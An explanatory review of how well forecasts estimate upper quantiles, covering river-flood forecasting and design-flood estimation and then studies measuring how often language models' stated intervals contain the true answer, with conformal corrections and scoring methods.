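The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) forecasts river flow up to 15 days ahead. It feeds an ensemble of weather forecasts into a hydrological model, which simulates how rain and melting snow reach each river. Each weather forecast produces one possible sequence of river flows, called a member. Forecasters sort the members by their flow on a given day to get quantiles for that day. Matthews, Barnard and colleagues (2022) tested 11-member ensembles in *Evaluating the impact of post-processing medium-range ensemble streamflow forecasts*. In an ensemble of that size, the sixth member is the median, and each member above a threshold adds one eleventh to the probability of exceeding it.

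A small ensemble can't describe the tail by itself. With 11 members, if the actual flow is equally likely to fall at any rank among them, it has a 1-in-12 chance of exceeding them all, so the highest member is only about the 92nd percentile. The live version of EFAS has 73 members, which puts the highest between the 98th and 99th percentiles, so estimating the 99th percentile still requires an assumption about the tail's shape.

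Raw ensembles are also usually too narrow. The US National Weather Service divides the uncertainty of a river forecast into weather uncertainty and hydrologic uncertainty, which comes from the river model and its starting conditions. The ensemble's members differ in their weather, but they typically share one river model and one estimate of how wet the soil is, so an error in that estimate affects all of them.

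Suppose differences among the weather forecasts give the predicted river level a standard deviation of 30 cm, and hydrologic errors, which the ensemble leaves out, have a standard deviation of 40 cm. If both are normal and independent, the total standard deviation is 50 cm. The river will then exceed the ensemble's 95th percentile 16% of the time instead of 5%, although it will still exceed the median half the time. For the next day, when the weather forecasts have barely diverged, the ensemble's standard deviation might be only 10 cm. With the same hydrologic errors, the river would exceed the 95th percentile 35% of the time. Matthews and colleagues also describe raw ensembles as too narrow, particularly at short range.

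The disagreement among neural networks in an ensemble can also understate their errors, especially at high flows. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten networks on the same data from 269 rivers in western Canada, varying only the randomness of the training. They compared the networks' disagreement with their errors in 2013–22. The errors were 2.1 times as large as the disagreement implied at the lowest predicted flows and 4.3 times as large at the highest. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, flows would exceed a 95th percentile based on that disagreement 22% of the time at the low end and 35% at the high end, instead of 5%. The disagreement ranked the forecasts well by size of error, but predicted flow ranked them almost as well.

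### Learning quantiles from past errors

Forecasters can correct the spread without modelling each source of error. Weerts, Winsemius and Verkade (2011), in *Estimation of predictive hydrological uncertainty using quantile regression*, did this for rivers in England and Wales. They started from single-valued forecasts, not ensembles, and collected the errors of past forecasts at each lead time. Because errors usually grow with the water level in an irregular way, they converted the forecasts and errors to a normal scale by rank. They then used quantile regression to fit a straight line for each of five quantiles of the error, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, relating that quantile to the forecast water level.

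A forecaster applies the correction by adding the error quantiles to a new forecast. If the 95th percentile of past errors is 0.2 metres for forecasts of 1 metre and 0.5 metres for forecasts of 2 metres, the corrected 95th percentiles are 1.2 and 2.5 metres.

Weerts and colleagues fitted the lines to data from 2006 and 2007 and tested them on later forecasts. The table shows how often the observed level fell inside the corrected ranges between January 2008 and July 2009. Todmorden is in northern England, and the other two gauges are in south London.

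| Gauge | Hours ahead | Inside the 50% range | Inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todmorden | 2 | 61.8% | 89.2% |
| Todmorden | 12 | 48.0% | 89.7% |
| Todmorden | 24 | 39.9% | 90.4% |
| Catford Hill | 3 | 56.4% | 96.7% |
| Catford Hill | 12 | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Catford Hill | 21 | 42.8% | 92.3% |
| Manor House Gardens | 3 | 65.1% | 96.0% |
| Manor House Gardens | 12 | 55.4% | 94.4% |
| Manor House Gardens | 21 | 55.0% | 94.2% |

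At Todmorden, the outer range was almost exactly right, while the inner range was off by up to 12 percentage points in these rows. In experiments on people, by contrast, the outer fractiles were further off than the quartiles. Quantile regression fits each quantile separately to actual errors, so it has no built-in tendency to pull the outer quantiles towards the centre. In London, the outer ranges were too wide. For forecasts three hours ahead at Catford Hill, only 3.3% of water levels fell outside the 90% range, instead of 10%. Weerts and colleagues suggest that the test period, which had few floods, may have differed from the period they used for fitting.

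Weerts and colleagues also checked each quantile separately at 17 places on the upper Severn, up to 48 hours ahead. At most of them, the share of water levels that fell below each quantile, including the median and the 95th percentile, was close to the stated share. The main exception was Caersws, where the forecasts had a large bias that was worse in the test period than in the fitting period, so a correction learned from the fitting period could not fully remove it.

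These results cover all water levels, and most hours have no flood. Weerts and colleagues had too few cases of high water to judge the method at those levels, where forecasters need it most.

A better central estimate can also improve estimates of the tails. *Nonnegativity Shapes Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tested 90% and 99% ranges for daily flow in 42 farming catchments in Iowa. With some methods, 14% to 29% of flows fell below the range, compared with the expected 5% for the 90% range and 0.5% for the 99% range. Replacing those methods' own estimates of the mean with the output of a separate river simulation reduced these misses by 86% to 91%. With another method, too many flows were above the range.

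### Ordinary flow and flood level

The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) corrects its ensemble forecasts at gauged sites. It estimates hydrologic errors from past records and the last 40 days of flow, widens the spread due to weather if recent forecasts were too narrow, and combines both sources of uncertainty. Matthews and colleagues compared raw and corrected forecasts at 522 gauges from January 2017 to January 2019.

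The correction improved the median at most gauges. At the worst gauges, the raw median averaged about a tenth of the observed flow or about ten times the observed flow, and the corrected medians were much closer. The table compares the probabilities of exceeding two thresholds, a river's mean flow and the average of its yearly maximum flows. The last row shows the share of the gap between raw and perfect forecasts that the correction closed, measured by how well forecasts separate days above the threshold from days below it.

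| | Mean flow | Average yearly maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Observations above the threshold | 118,888 | 2,783 |
| Raw probabilities | Low ones too low, high ones too high | Too high, and almost unrelated to how often floods occurred |
| Corrected probabilities | More reliable, but low ones still too low | Still too high, but by less |
| Gap closed, 1–5 days ahead | 80% | 48% |

The correction therefore helped less at flood level. If the river has been low and only a few ensemble members predict a peak, the river's recent behaviour outweighs them, and the corrected forecast may show no peak even when a flood is coming. For forecasts three days ahead, the correction made the overall score worse at eight gauges, because the raw forecasts captured short, high peaks better.

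Matthews and colleagues also report that both versions often under-predicted high flows, which seems to contradict the finding that their flood probabilities were too high. The forecaster's dilemma can explain this, because even perfect forecasts look too low on the days with the highest observed flows. This effect can be large. Gallant and Wilson's forecasts were too low by an average of 1.3 mm of water per day on the tenth of days with the highest observed flow, but by only 0.25 mm on the tenth with the highest predicted flow.

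The same caution applies to the National Weather Service's Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service (HEFS) in the US. Brown (2013), in *Verification of temperature, precipitation and streamflow forecasts*, tested it on the weather of 1979–99 in eight river basins. The larger the observed rainfall, the more the forecasts underestimated it, and outside northern California they often gave no warning of the largest totals. Selecting cases by outcome would produce some of this shortfall, but Brown attributes it mainly to the weather model's failure to identify unusually heavy rain, and a statistical correction cannot add a storm that the original forecasts missed.

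Reed and MacFarlane (2019), in *Validation of NWS Hydrologic Ensemble Forecast Service (HEFS) Real-Time Products*, checked live forecasts at 103 gauges in the Mid-Atlantic states between January 2017 and September 2019. They scored warnings the way the NHC scores forecasts of rapid intensification, so missed floods and false alarms lowered the score. The best score was 0.29 for the "caution" level but only about 0.1 for minor flooding. For minor floods, HEFS scored best when warnings were triggered at a 10% chance. An extra warning raises this score whenever the odds of a flood are higher than the score itself. With a score of 0.1, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would do best with a trigger of about 9%, so the low trigger doesn't prove that HEFS's probabilities were too low.

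A better reason to expect the short-range forecasts to be too narrow is that the Mid-Atlantic forecasters run them without the hydrologic correction. They leave it out because its automatic adjustments can conflict with the ones they make by hand. Kim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2018) found in *Assessing the Skill of Medium-Range Ensemble Precipitation and Streamflow Forecasts* that this correction was valuable for high flows in north Texas. Adding longer-range rainfall forecasts extended useful warning of the highest 1% of daily flows by about 1.5 days, but only with the correction.

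Google uses a machine-learning model to forecast floods, including on rivers without gauges, and publishes forecasts for over 80 countries. Nearing, Cohen and Dube (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, report that the model predicts five-year floods about as accurately as existing methods predict one-year floods, or better. This improves flood warnings, but it does not establish that the model's upper quantiles are calibrated. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) explains that a prediction counts as correct if the modelled and observed rivers cross their own five-year levels within two days of each other. A model that always predicted half the true flow could therefore get a perfect score, because its five-year level would also be half as high.

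Flood warnings also depend on where forecasters set the thresholds. *Using ensemble reforecasts to generate flood thresholds for improved global flood forecasting* reports that thresholds and forecast skill can both vary enormously with the sample of annual maximum flows used to calculate the thresholds.

### Estimating the 100-year flood

To estimate a design flood, hydrologists fit a distribution to the highest flow of each year. The US federal guidelines, Bulletin 17C, use the log-Pearson type III distribution. An analyst takes the logarithms of the annual peaks and calculates their mean, standard deviation and skewness, which determine the fitted distribution. The 100-year flood is its 99th percentile. Skewness is hard to estimate from 50 years of data, so the guidelines combine the river's own estimate with one from the surrounding region.

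Suppose a river has 50 recorded annual peaks with a median of 10,000 cubic feet per second, and the base-10 logarithms of those peaks have a standard deviation of 0.25 and no skew. The 100-year flood is then 10^(4 + 2.326 × 0.25), or about 38,000 cubic feet per second. The table shows approximate 90% confidence ranges if the analyst estimates the skewness from this river alone. The last column shows how often future peaks would exceed such estimates, averaged over many rivers with records of this length.

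| Design flood | Estimate | 90% confidence range | Stated yearly chance | Average actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 10,000 | 8,700–11,600 | 50% | 50% |
| 10-year | 20,900 | 17,400–25,100 | 10% | 10.4% |
| 100-year | 38,200 | 26,800–54,300 | 1% | 1.5% |

If the fitted curve were exactly right, the lower end of the range for the 100-year flood would be a 23-year flood and the upper end a 600-year flood. Knowing the skewness exactly would narrow the range to about 30,000–49,000.

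Floods exceed estimates of the 100-year flood about 1.5 times as often as stated, even though the assumed distribution has the right form and the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. The stated chance of exceedance is 1% each year, but the actual chance is 4.3% for an estimate at the lower end of the range and 0.2% for one at the upper end. Low estimates therefore raise the average chance more than high ones reduce it. For estimates of the median flood, these effects cancel.

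### Several 100-year floods in one region

Two 100-year floods can occur within a few years even when the estimate of the 100-year level is right. *Drawing a better understanding of flood quantiles from a bag* (2023) compares each year to drawing a marble from a bag, where the colours stand for floods of different sizes. About a quarter of 100-year periods contain two or more floods above the 100-year level, and more than a third contain none.

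Regions routinely have 100-year floods at some of their sites. If a region has 100 independent sites and the estimates are correct, an average of one site a year should have a 100-year flood. The chance of at least one in a given year is 63%, and the chance of three or more is 8%. Real sites are hit by the same storms, so their floods cluster, though the average is still one a year. For example, a region could have no 100-year floods for 19 years and then 20 in one week.

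A long enough count of floods can still show that the estimates are wrong. If they are right, 100 sites should have a combined total of about 30 100-year floods over 30 years. If the sites were independent, the standard error would be about 5, and a count of 60 would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. But if floods at different sites in the same year had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 18, and a count of 60 could be due to chance.

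### Tests on later data

A fair test estimates flood levels from one part of the record and counts how often flows exceed them in another. Gallant and Wilson did this for daily flows, though not for annual maxima, by calculating each river's percentiles from 1980–2005 and counting the days above them in 2013–22.

| Percentile in 1980–2005 | Days above it in 2013–22, relative to the number expected |
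|---|---|
| 90th | 1.15 |
| 95th | 1.26 |
| 99th | 1.51 |
| 99.5th | 1.64 |
| 99.9th | 2.30 |

Further into the tail, the estimates were worse in relative terms but better in percentage points, with the 90th percentile off by 1.5 points and the 99.9th by 0.13. The cause is harder to determine because a river spends only about nine days in 26 years above its 99.9th percentile, and many of those days belong to the same few floods, so the threshold itself was uncertain. Neighbouring rivers also share wet years, so one wet decade could raise the figures in every row.

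Estimates based on a single river's record can also be wrong for years. *A regional Bayesian POT model for flood frequency analysis* (2008) recalculated one site's 2-year to 20-year floods as its record lengthened from 1969. The estimates kept rising as larger floods occurred, including an extreme one in 1983, so the methods that relied most on local data had at first given estimates that were too low. At another site, an early extreme flood could have made the first estimates too high.

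A single site's record can barely test an estimate of the 100-year flood, because if the estimates are correct, two sites with 50 years of records each should together have only about one flood that exceeds them. *Bayesian regional flood frequency analysis for large catchments* (2018) describes a two-stage comparison of methods. Analysts first check reliability, which is whether floods occur as often as estimated. If several methods pass, they prefer the most stable one, whose estimates change least when it is fitted to different data. Analysts can check stability at any return period, even 1,000 years, but a stable method can still be wrong, for instance if it always assumes too light a tail.

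### Changing climate and land use

Like other extreme value estimates, standard design floods assume that the distribution does not change. Suppose a warmer climate makes every annual peak on the example river 20% larger. The chance of exceeding the old 100-year level then rises from 1% to 2.2% a year, making it a 45-year flood, while the chance of exceeding the old median rises from 50% to 62%. A modest shift in the whole distribution therefore raises the chance of extreme floods proportionally much more than the chance of exceeding the median, and could produce the pattern in Gallant and Wilson's counts.

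Land use can also change the tail. Weerts and colleagues describe the Ravensbourne in south London, where rain runs off paved ground so fast that the river often rises from its normal level to a warning threshold in about 30 minutes. Flood records from before such paving would be a poor guide to current peaks. Reservoirs and flood defences also change the distribution of floods, in some places shifting it downwards.

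Kim and colleagues point out that the statistical corrections in HEFS also assume that the river does not change, which may be false because of urban growth and climate change around Dallas and Fort Worth. But forecasters can refit a short-range correction after a few years of new forecast errors, while they need decades of new flood peaks to re-estimate the 100-year flood.

### How much feedback each estimate gets

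The best-calibrated tail estimates in this section are the corrected short-range forecasts on the upper Severn, where the 95th percentiles were about right at most gauges up to two days ahead. Their calibration comes from a statistical fit to past errors and from outcomes that arrive within hours. Water levels should exceed a correct 95th percentile ten times in about 200 independent forecasts, so forecasters soon learn if it is too low. This evidence covers the full range of water levels, but at flood level the EFAS probabilities were unreliable even after correction.

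A river takes about 1,000 years to exceed its 100-year flood level ten times at one site. Engineers can pool sites to test whether their methods work on average, but they will rarely learn whether the estimate for a particular bridge was right. They also have good reason to treat that estimate as somewhat too low, because even the correct method, applied to 50 years of data, produces levels that rivers exceed about 1.5 times as often as stated.

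## Tests of the intervals language models state

Researchers can ask a language model hundreds of questions with known answers in a day, whereas engineers may wait decades to learn whether a flood estimate was too low. Several groups have run such tests since 2025 and counted how often the models' ranges contained the correct answer. Most of the ranges were far too narrow.

### Getting a distribution from a language model

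The simplest method is to ask the model for bounds, such as a 5th and a 95th percentile. This works with any model and lets it reason before it answers, but asking for many quantiles at once can fail. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a test of time-series forecasts, used only medians from language models because requests for many quantiles exceeded the output length and produced badly formatted answers.

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and treat the answers as a sample. The answers vary because models generate text partly at random. The 95th smallest of 100 answers is then an estimate of the 95th percentile. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) calculates the CRPS from ten sampled forecasts per case, but ten samples, like a small ensemble of river forecasts, reveal little about the tail. The spread also depends on the temperature, a setting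 that controls how random the output is, and it is zero when a model gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

The third method uses the probabilities a model calculates for every possible next token, or short piece of text. If the answer is a single token, such as a power of ten, these probabilities form a distribution over answers. Suppose a model puts 3% on 10⁴, 17% on 10⁵, 50% on 10⁶, 25% on 10⁷ and 5% on 10⁸. The three most likely answers have 92% of the probability, so a 90% range runs from 10⁵ to 10⁷. This method needs only one query, but many numbers take several tokens, and some companies reveal few of the probabilities or none. If a company reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, the far tail is missing.

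*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) estimates the quantiles of a model's own answers from its internal representations, without generating any answers. Even a perfect estimate would therefore reproduce the model's miscalibration.

### Order-of-magnitude questions

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval in *LLMs are Overconfident*. It is a set of rough estimation questions from a school science competition, and each answer is a power of ten. They tested three small models of the time (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a fast version of Grok) on 500 questions, asking for ranges at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Ranges given at higher confidence levels contained the answer barely more often, much as people barely widen their ranges when asked for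 more confidence.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, the only one of the three models whose token probabilities were sufficiently available. The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the range misses the answer, so lower is better.

| Requested level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated ranges | Score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
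| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Ranges calculated from token probabilities had much better coverage, but at the 90% level they scored worse, apparently because they were so wide. Token probabilities are not reliably better on other questions either. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) calculated central 80% ranges from the token probabilities of seven models, including the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B. The ranges contained the reference value in only 4% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model.

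Some of the misses in FermiEval may come from errors in the answer key. One of the paper's four sample questions is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the listed answer is 10¹³. The state covers about 46,000 square miles and a penny is three quarters of an inch wide, so the correct number is about 3 × 10¹⁴. A model that gave a narrow range around the correct number would be marked wrong at every confidence level. Errors like this make coverage look lower than it is and make it appear to rise less as stated confidence rises, but one example does not show how common they are.

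### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a probability distribution for the answer but uses only a random slice of it in each response. The slice contains a share β of the probability, and the model reports the slice's quantiles as if they were those of the full distribution. An interval containing 90% of the slice therefore contains only 0.9β of the full distribution. If the full distribution is calibrated, coverage equals β times the requested level, so it can never exceed β.

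With β at 0.65, the hypothesis predicts coverage of 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage roughly matched these figures, given a standard error of about 2 points. But a model that gave the same range at every requested level would produce nearly the same results. Asking for 50% ranges would separate the two explanations, because the hypothesis predicts coverage of about 33% at that level, while a fixed range would still cover about 65%. FermiEval did not test any level below 90%.

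The hypothesis also implies that asking the same question repeatedly can correct the ranges. With β at 0.65, the lower end of a 90% range could fall anywhere between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution, depending on the slice. Over many answers, the 5th percentile of the lower ends falls at percentile 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5 of the full distribution, where the lower end should be. The 95th percentile of the upper ends likewise falls at the 95th percentile of the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that this method works for any β, but they report no test of it.

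Running such a test on a few hundred questions would take little compute. If the combined ranges still contained the answer only 65% of the time, either the slices are not random in the way the proof assumes or the full distribution is wrong. The proof needs that randomness because, if a model always left out the same tail, repeated questions would never reveal it.

### A conformal adjustment

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, an analyst can use its past errors to calculate how much to widen them. In a conformal adjustment, the analyst measures how far the correct answer to each of n past questions fell outside the stated range, counting the distance as negative if the answer fell inside. For a 90% range, the analyst then sorts these distances from smallest to largest, takes the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and moves both ends of every new range outwards by that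 amount.

Suppose a model has answered 19 questions, and its stated 90% ranges contained 12 of the answers. The other seven answers fell outside the ranges by 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 powers of ten. For 90% coverage, the method extends both ends of each new range by the 18th smallest of the 19 distances, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. That distance is 3 powers of ten, so a new range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes 10¹ to 10⁹. For 95% coverage, the method uses the 19th smallest distance, which is 6 powers of ten. For 99%, the position rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 distances, so the method needs at least 99 past questions.

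If the new questions come from the same mix as the old ones, the adjusted ranges contain at least 90% of answers on average. In FermiEval, where 500 further questions were available for the adjustment, coverage came close to the requested levels. The average interval score of the three models also improved.

| Requested level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
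| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The large gain at 99% is partly due to the scoring formula. The penalty for each unit of distance outside the range is 20 at the 90% level, 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%. The scores before adjustment rose almost in proportion to this penalty, so nearly all of each score came from true values that fell outside the range.

This adjustment corrects the range as a whole, not each end separately. If all seven misses in the example were above the range, lowering the bottom end by three powers of ten brought none of them inside it. Someone who needs only a 95th percentile can instead measure how far each answer was above the stated upper end, take the distance at position 0.95 × (n + 1), and move only the upper end by that distance.

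### Forecasts of news events

FermiEval's questions have fixed answers, so they do not test forecasting. For QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko used news reports to generate 1,000 questions with outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. The table shows the results for eight of the models.

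| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Coverage may have been lower on genuinely uncertain questions. A model with a good search tool could find the answers to two of the paper's three sample questions. One is about the death toll of an Air India crash in June 2025, and the other is about a climate finance commitment that governments agreed in 2024.

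Coverage fell as the true values grew. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Grouping the questions by outcome could explain some of this decline, because it makes forecasts of large values look too low, as in the forecaster's dilemma. Small counts are also easier to cover, since an interval of four or five whole numbers includes much of the range from 1 to 10.

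Search helped weaker models most, and did not clearly improve coverage for stronger ones. With only a short background text, GPT-5.1's intervals contained 76% to 78% of outcomes and Sonnet 4.5's contained 70% to 73%, slightly more than each model's intervals did with search. Better information may have narrowed the intervals as well as improved their centres, as expertise did for people. Coverage fell from about 86% on questions that took one round of search to 65% on those that took five, probably because models searched longer on harder questions.

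More reasoning had mixed effects on coverage. Going from low to high effort raised it from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 70% to 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5.1, it went from 77% to 76%.

Unlike the small models in FermiEval, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro responded to the requested confidence level, giving wider ranges at 95% than at 80%. But their coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose. When no level was stated, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Opus 4.6. It therefore helps to specify how often an upper bound may be exceeded when asking a model for one.

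The same model can look underconfident in another format. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had 15 models assign probabilities to the options in 200 multiple-choice questions. Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, and its stated confidence was lower than its accuracy on all four question types.

### What two-sided coverage leaves out

Forecasters whose 90% intervals contain 75% of outcomes can differ in how often outcomes fall above the interval. The table gives three invented examples of such forecasters, all with normally distributed errors.

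| Forecaster's error | Outcomes below the range | Outcomes above the range | Outcomes above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre correct, range 30% too narrow | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Width correct, centre too low | 0.5% | 24.5% | 83% |
| Width correct, centre too high | 24.5% | 0.5% | 17% |

The first forecaster has perfect medians but poor upper bounds. The third has poor medians, but outcomes almost never exceed the upper bounds. Widening the range is the right correction only for the first. *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches and a degeneracy index* (2026), a statistical paper, addresses this by reporting coverage separately for the lower and upper ends of the range.

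QuantSightBench does not show which of these errors the models make. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a median with every range, but they do not report how often outcomes exceeded the medians or the upper ends. Scoring each quantile separately, as some tests of other forecasting models do, would identify the errors.

### Population statistics

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the ends of the distribution separately. It used 178 statistics drawn from data on US health, jobs and company finance, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Statistics that combine conditions in this way are unlikely to appear in training data. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, gave a full probability distribution for each statistic by choosing its form and parameters.

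A quarter of the true values should fall in each quarter of a calibrated distribution. Too many fell in the lowest quarter in all three fields, so the models tended to estimate too high. For company finance, too many also fell in the highest quarter, so the distributions were also too narrow. Even the best models' intervals in that field had to extend about three standard deviations on each side of the mean to include 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution.

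Renda and colleagues also compared three ways of asking o4-mini and GPT-4o for a distribution: by its parameters, by five percentiles from the 5th to the 95th, or by its mean and standard deviation. The choice made little difference to accuracy or calibration. This is the most direct evidence in these studies on whether asking a model for quantiles improves its forecast, and it suggests not. But every answer described a normal, log-normal or beta distribution, which limited how much asking about the tail could change the tail's shape.

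*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results. It tested whether language models could stand in for human experts, using 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. Eleven models, most from late 2025, gave 95% ranges that contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 covered 43%, GPT-5.2 20% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under 10%. Higher reasoning effort made the ranges wider but did not significantly improve coverage when the models were pooled.

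The wording of the questions may have contributed. One question was what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness, and the answer had to include "a 95% confidence interval". A model could reasonably interpret this as a survey's margin of error. For a share of 20% and a survey of 500 people, that margin is only 3.5 percentage points on each side, and it leaves out the model's uncertainty about what the survey found. Renda and colleagues explicitly asked for uncertainty about the population figure, which makes this misreading less likely.

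The centres of the intervals were often wrong too. On questions about percentages in a US health survey, the median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. The models in OpenEstimate, which used data from the same survey, tended to estimate too high instead. The two studies tested different models on different statistics, so a correction learned in one could make the intervals in the other worse.

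Web search made estimates worse overall in a small trial with four models and 25 questions per dataset. The typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but this could be chance because there were so few questions.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the ranges with a conformal adjustment that scales with each range's width. They divided each past error by the width of the stated range, took a high quantile of the results, and extended each new range by that many widths on both sides of the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 30%, the stated range is 27% to 33% and the quantile is 3, the new range extends 18 points each way, from 12% to 48%. The quantile was typically between 2 and 5. They describe this as widening the ranges two to five times, but their formula makes the new ranges four to ten times as wide as the stated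 ones.

Coverage then came close to 95% in most cases, but each adjustment used at most 30 past answers. With 30 answers, the rule for 95% coverage selects the largest error, so a different sample of questions could easily have given a much larger or smaller adjustment. The paper recommends at least 15 past answers, but the rule needs at least 19.

### Newer models with data to analyse

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3. The models received a description of an invented situation and a table of data, wrote code to analyse it, and estimated how strongly one variable affected another. Across 2,231 answers, their 95% ranges contained the true effect 39% of the time. The rate was 46% for GPT-6 Astra and highest for GLM 5.3.

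These ranges differ from the others as evidence because the models usually calculated them with standard statistical methods instead of estimating their own confidence. Such methods account for limited sample size but can miss other sources of error. Coverage was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when measurement errors were most severe. The models generally recognized those errors, and nearly all of the failed analyses used the extra data supplied to correct them, but the ranges were still too narrow.

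Of the ranges that missed the true effect, Leban and colleagues classified 72% as centred well enough but too narrow, and 27% as centred on a wrong estimate. To include the true effect, the typical range needed to be 2.7 times as wide in the first group and 7.1 times as wide in the second.

This division probably understates how often the centre was wrong. In one case, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with a range of −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate missed 86% of the effect but still counted as acceptable, because the study's measure of relative error divides by one plus the size of the effect. All eight leading models missed the true value on all three attempts. Measurement noise had hidden most of the effect, so a wider range would have contained the true value but still been centred near zero.

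## Model forecasts scored one quantile at a time

Scoring each quantile separately shows whether a forecast's centre or its tail is wrong, which two-sided coverage does not. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) of the Forecasting Research Institute scored 29 language models this way in *Is Capability a Liability?* They found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates and may then stop. The difference between more and less capable models was largest at the 90th percentile.

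### Capability and accuracy

The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of each quantity. Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and calculated its rank correlation with accuracy. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

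One test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires. The researchers had computer players compete, stopped each game partway through, and gave the language models a detailed report on its current state. The models then forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury at seven later points. The games were new, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

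Another test used weekly measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The models received the first 12 weeks of a season as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. The test included all 1,339 state seasons with enough data and cases, whether or not growth ended abruptly. In the table, the measles results are for 2 and 16 weeks ahead, and the game results are for the first and last of the seven points.

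| Data | Score | Correlation, short horizon | Correlation, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, all six quantities | CRPS | +0.67 | −0.42 |
| Game, four quantities that often fall | Pinball loss, 90th percentile | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Measles | CRPS | +0.64 | −0.42 |
| Measles | Pinball loss, 90th percentile | +0.63 | −0.44 |

The correlations for the 10th percentile changed much less with the horizon. The four quantities that often fall in the game are treasury, territory, population and number of cities. More capable models did slightly better on the other two, the number of technologies and an overall score, even at the longest horizon. The treasury contributed much of the effect. The correlation for the other three quantities that often fall was −0.26 at the longest horizon, which could be chance.

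To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The models saw 60 days of data and forecast up to 210 days ahead, and more capable models did worse (correlation −0.62). The control series grew in a straight line before a similar drop. The paper reports the control result inconsistently, as a correlation of +0.61 in the main text, +0.52 in one appendix and null in another. More capable models did not do worse in any of these versions, so a sudden drop alone does not seem to cause the problem. Influenza, which rises less steeply than measles, showed no significant relationship.

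The correlations were also negative for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries (−0.54), house prices in 19 US cities three years after December 2005 (−0.67), and consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations (−0.59). But the researchers chose these series because they knew the trend had broken. As in the forecaster's dilemma, this selection favours any model that predicts growth will stop, even if it does badly when growth continues. The 19 cities also went through the same housing crash, so they are not independent cases. The game and measles results are better evidence because the researchers did not select those cases by outcome.

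The size of the effect is uncertain because there are only about 28 models, and many of them are closely related. Leaving out the three Mistral models weakens the measles correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, which could be due to chance. But keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthens the measles correlation to −0.53 and the game correlation to −0.68.

### Model size and post-training

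More capable models differ from less capable ones in many ways, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1: the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each version forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 series with steady linear growth. The table shows the median CRPS (lower is better) for forecasts 210 days ahead.

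| Series and version | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemics, before post-training | 190 | 680 |
| Epidemics, after post-training | 230 | 23,000 |
| Linear growth, before post-training | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| Linear growth, after post-training | 6.4 | 5.4 |

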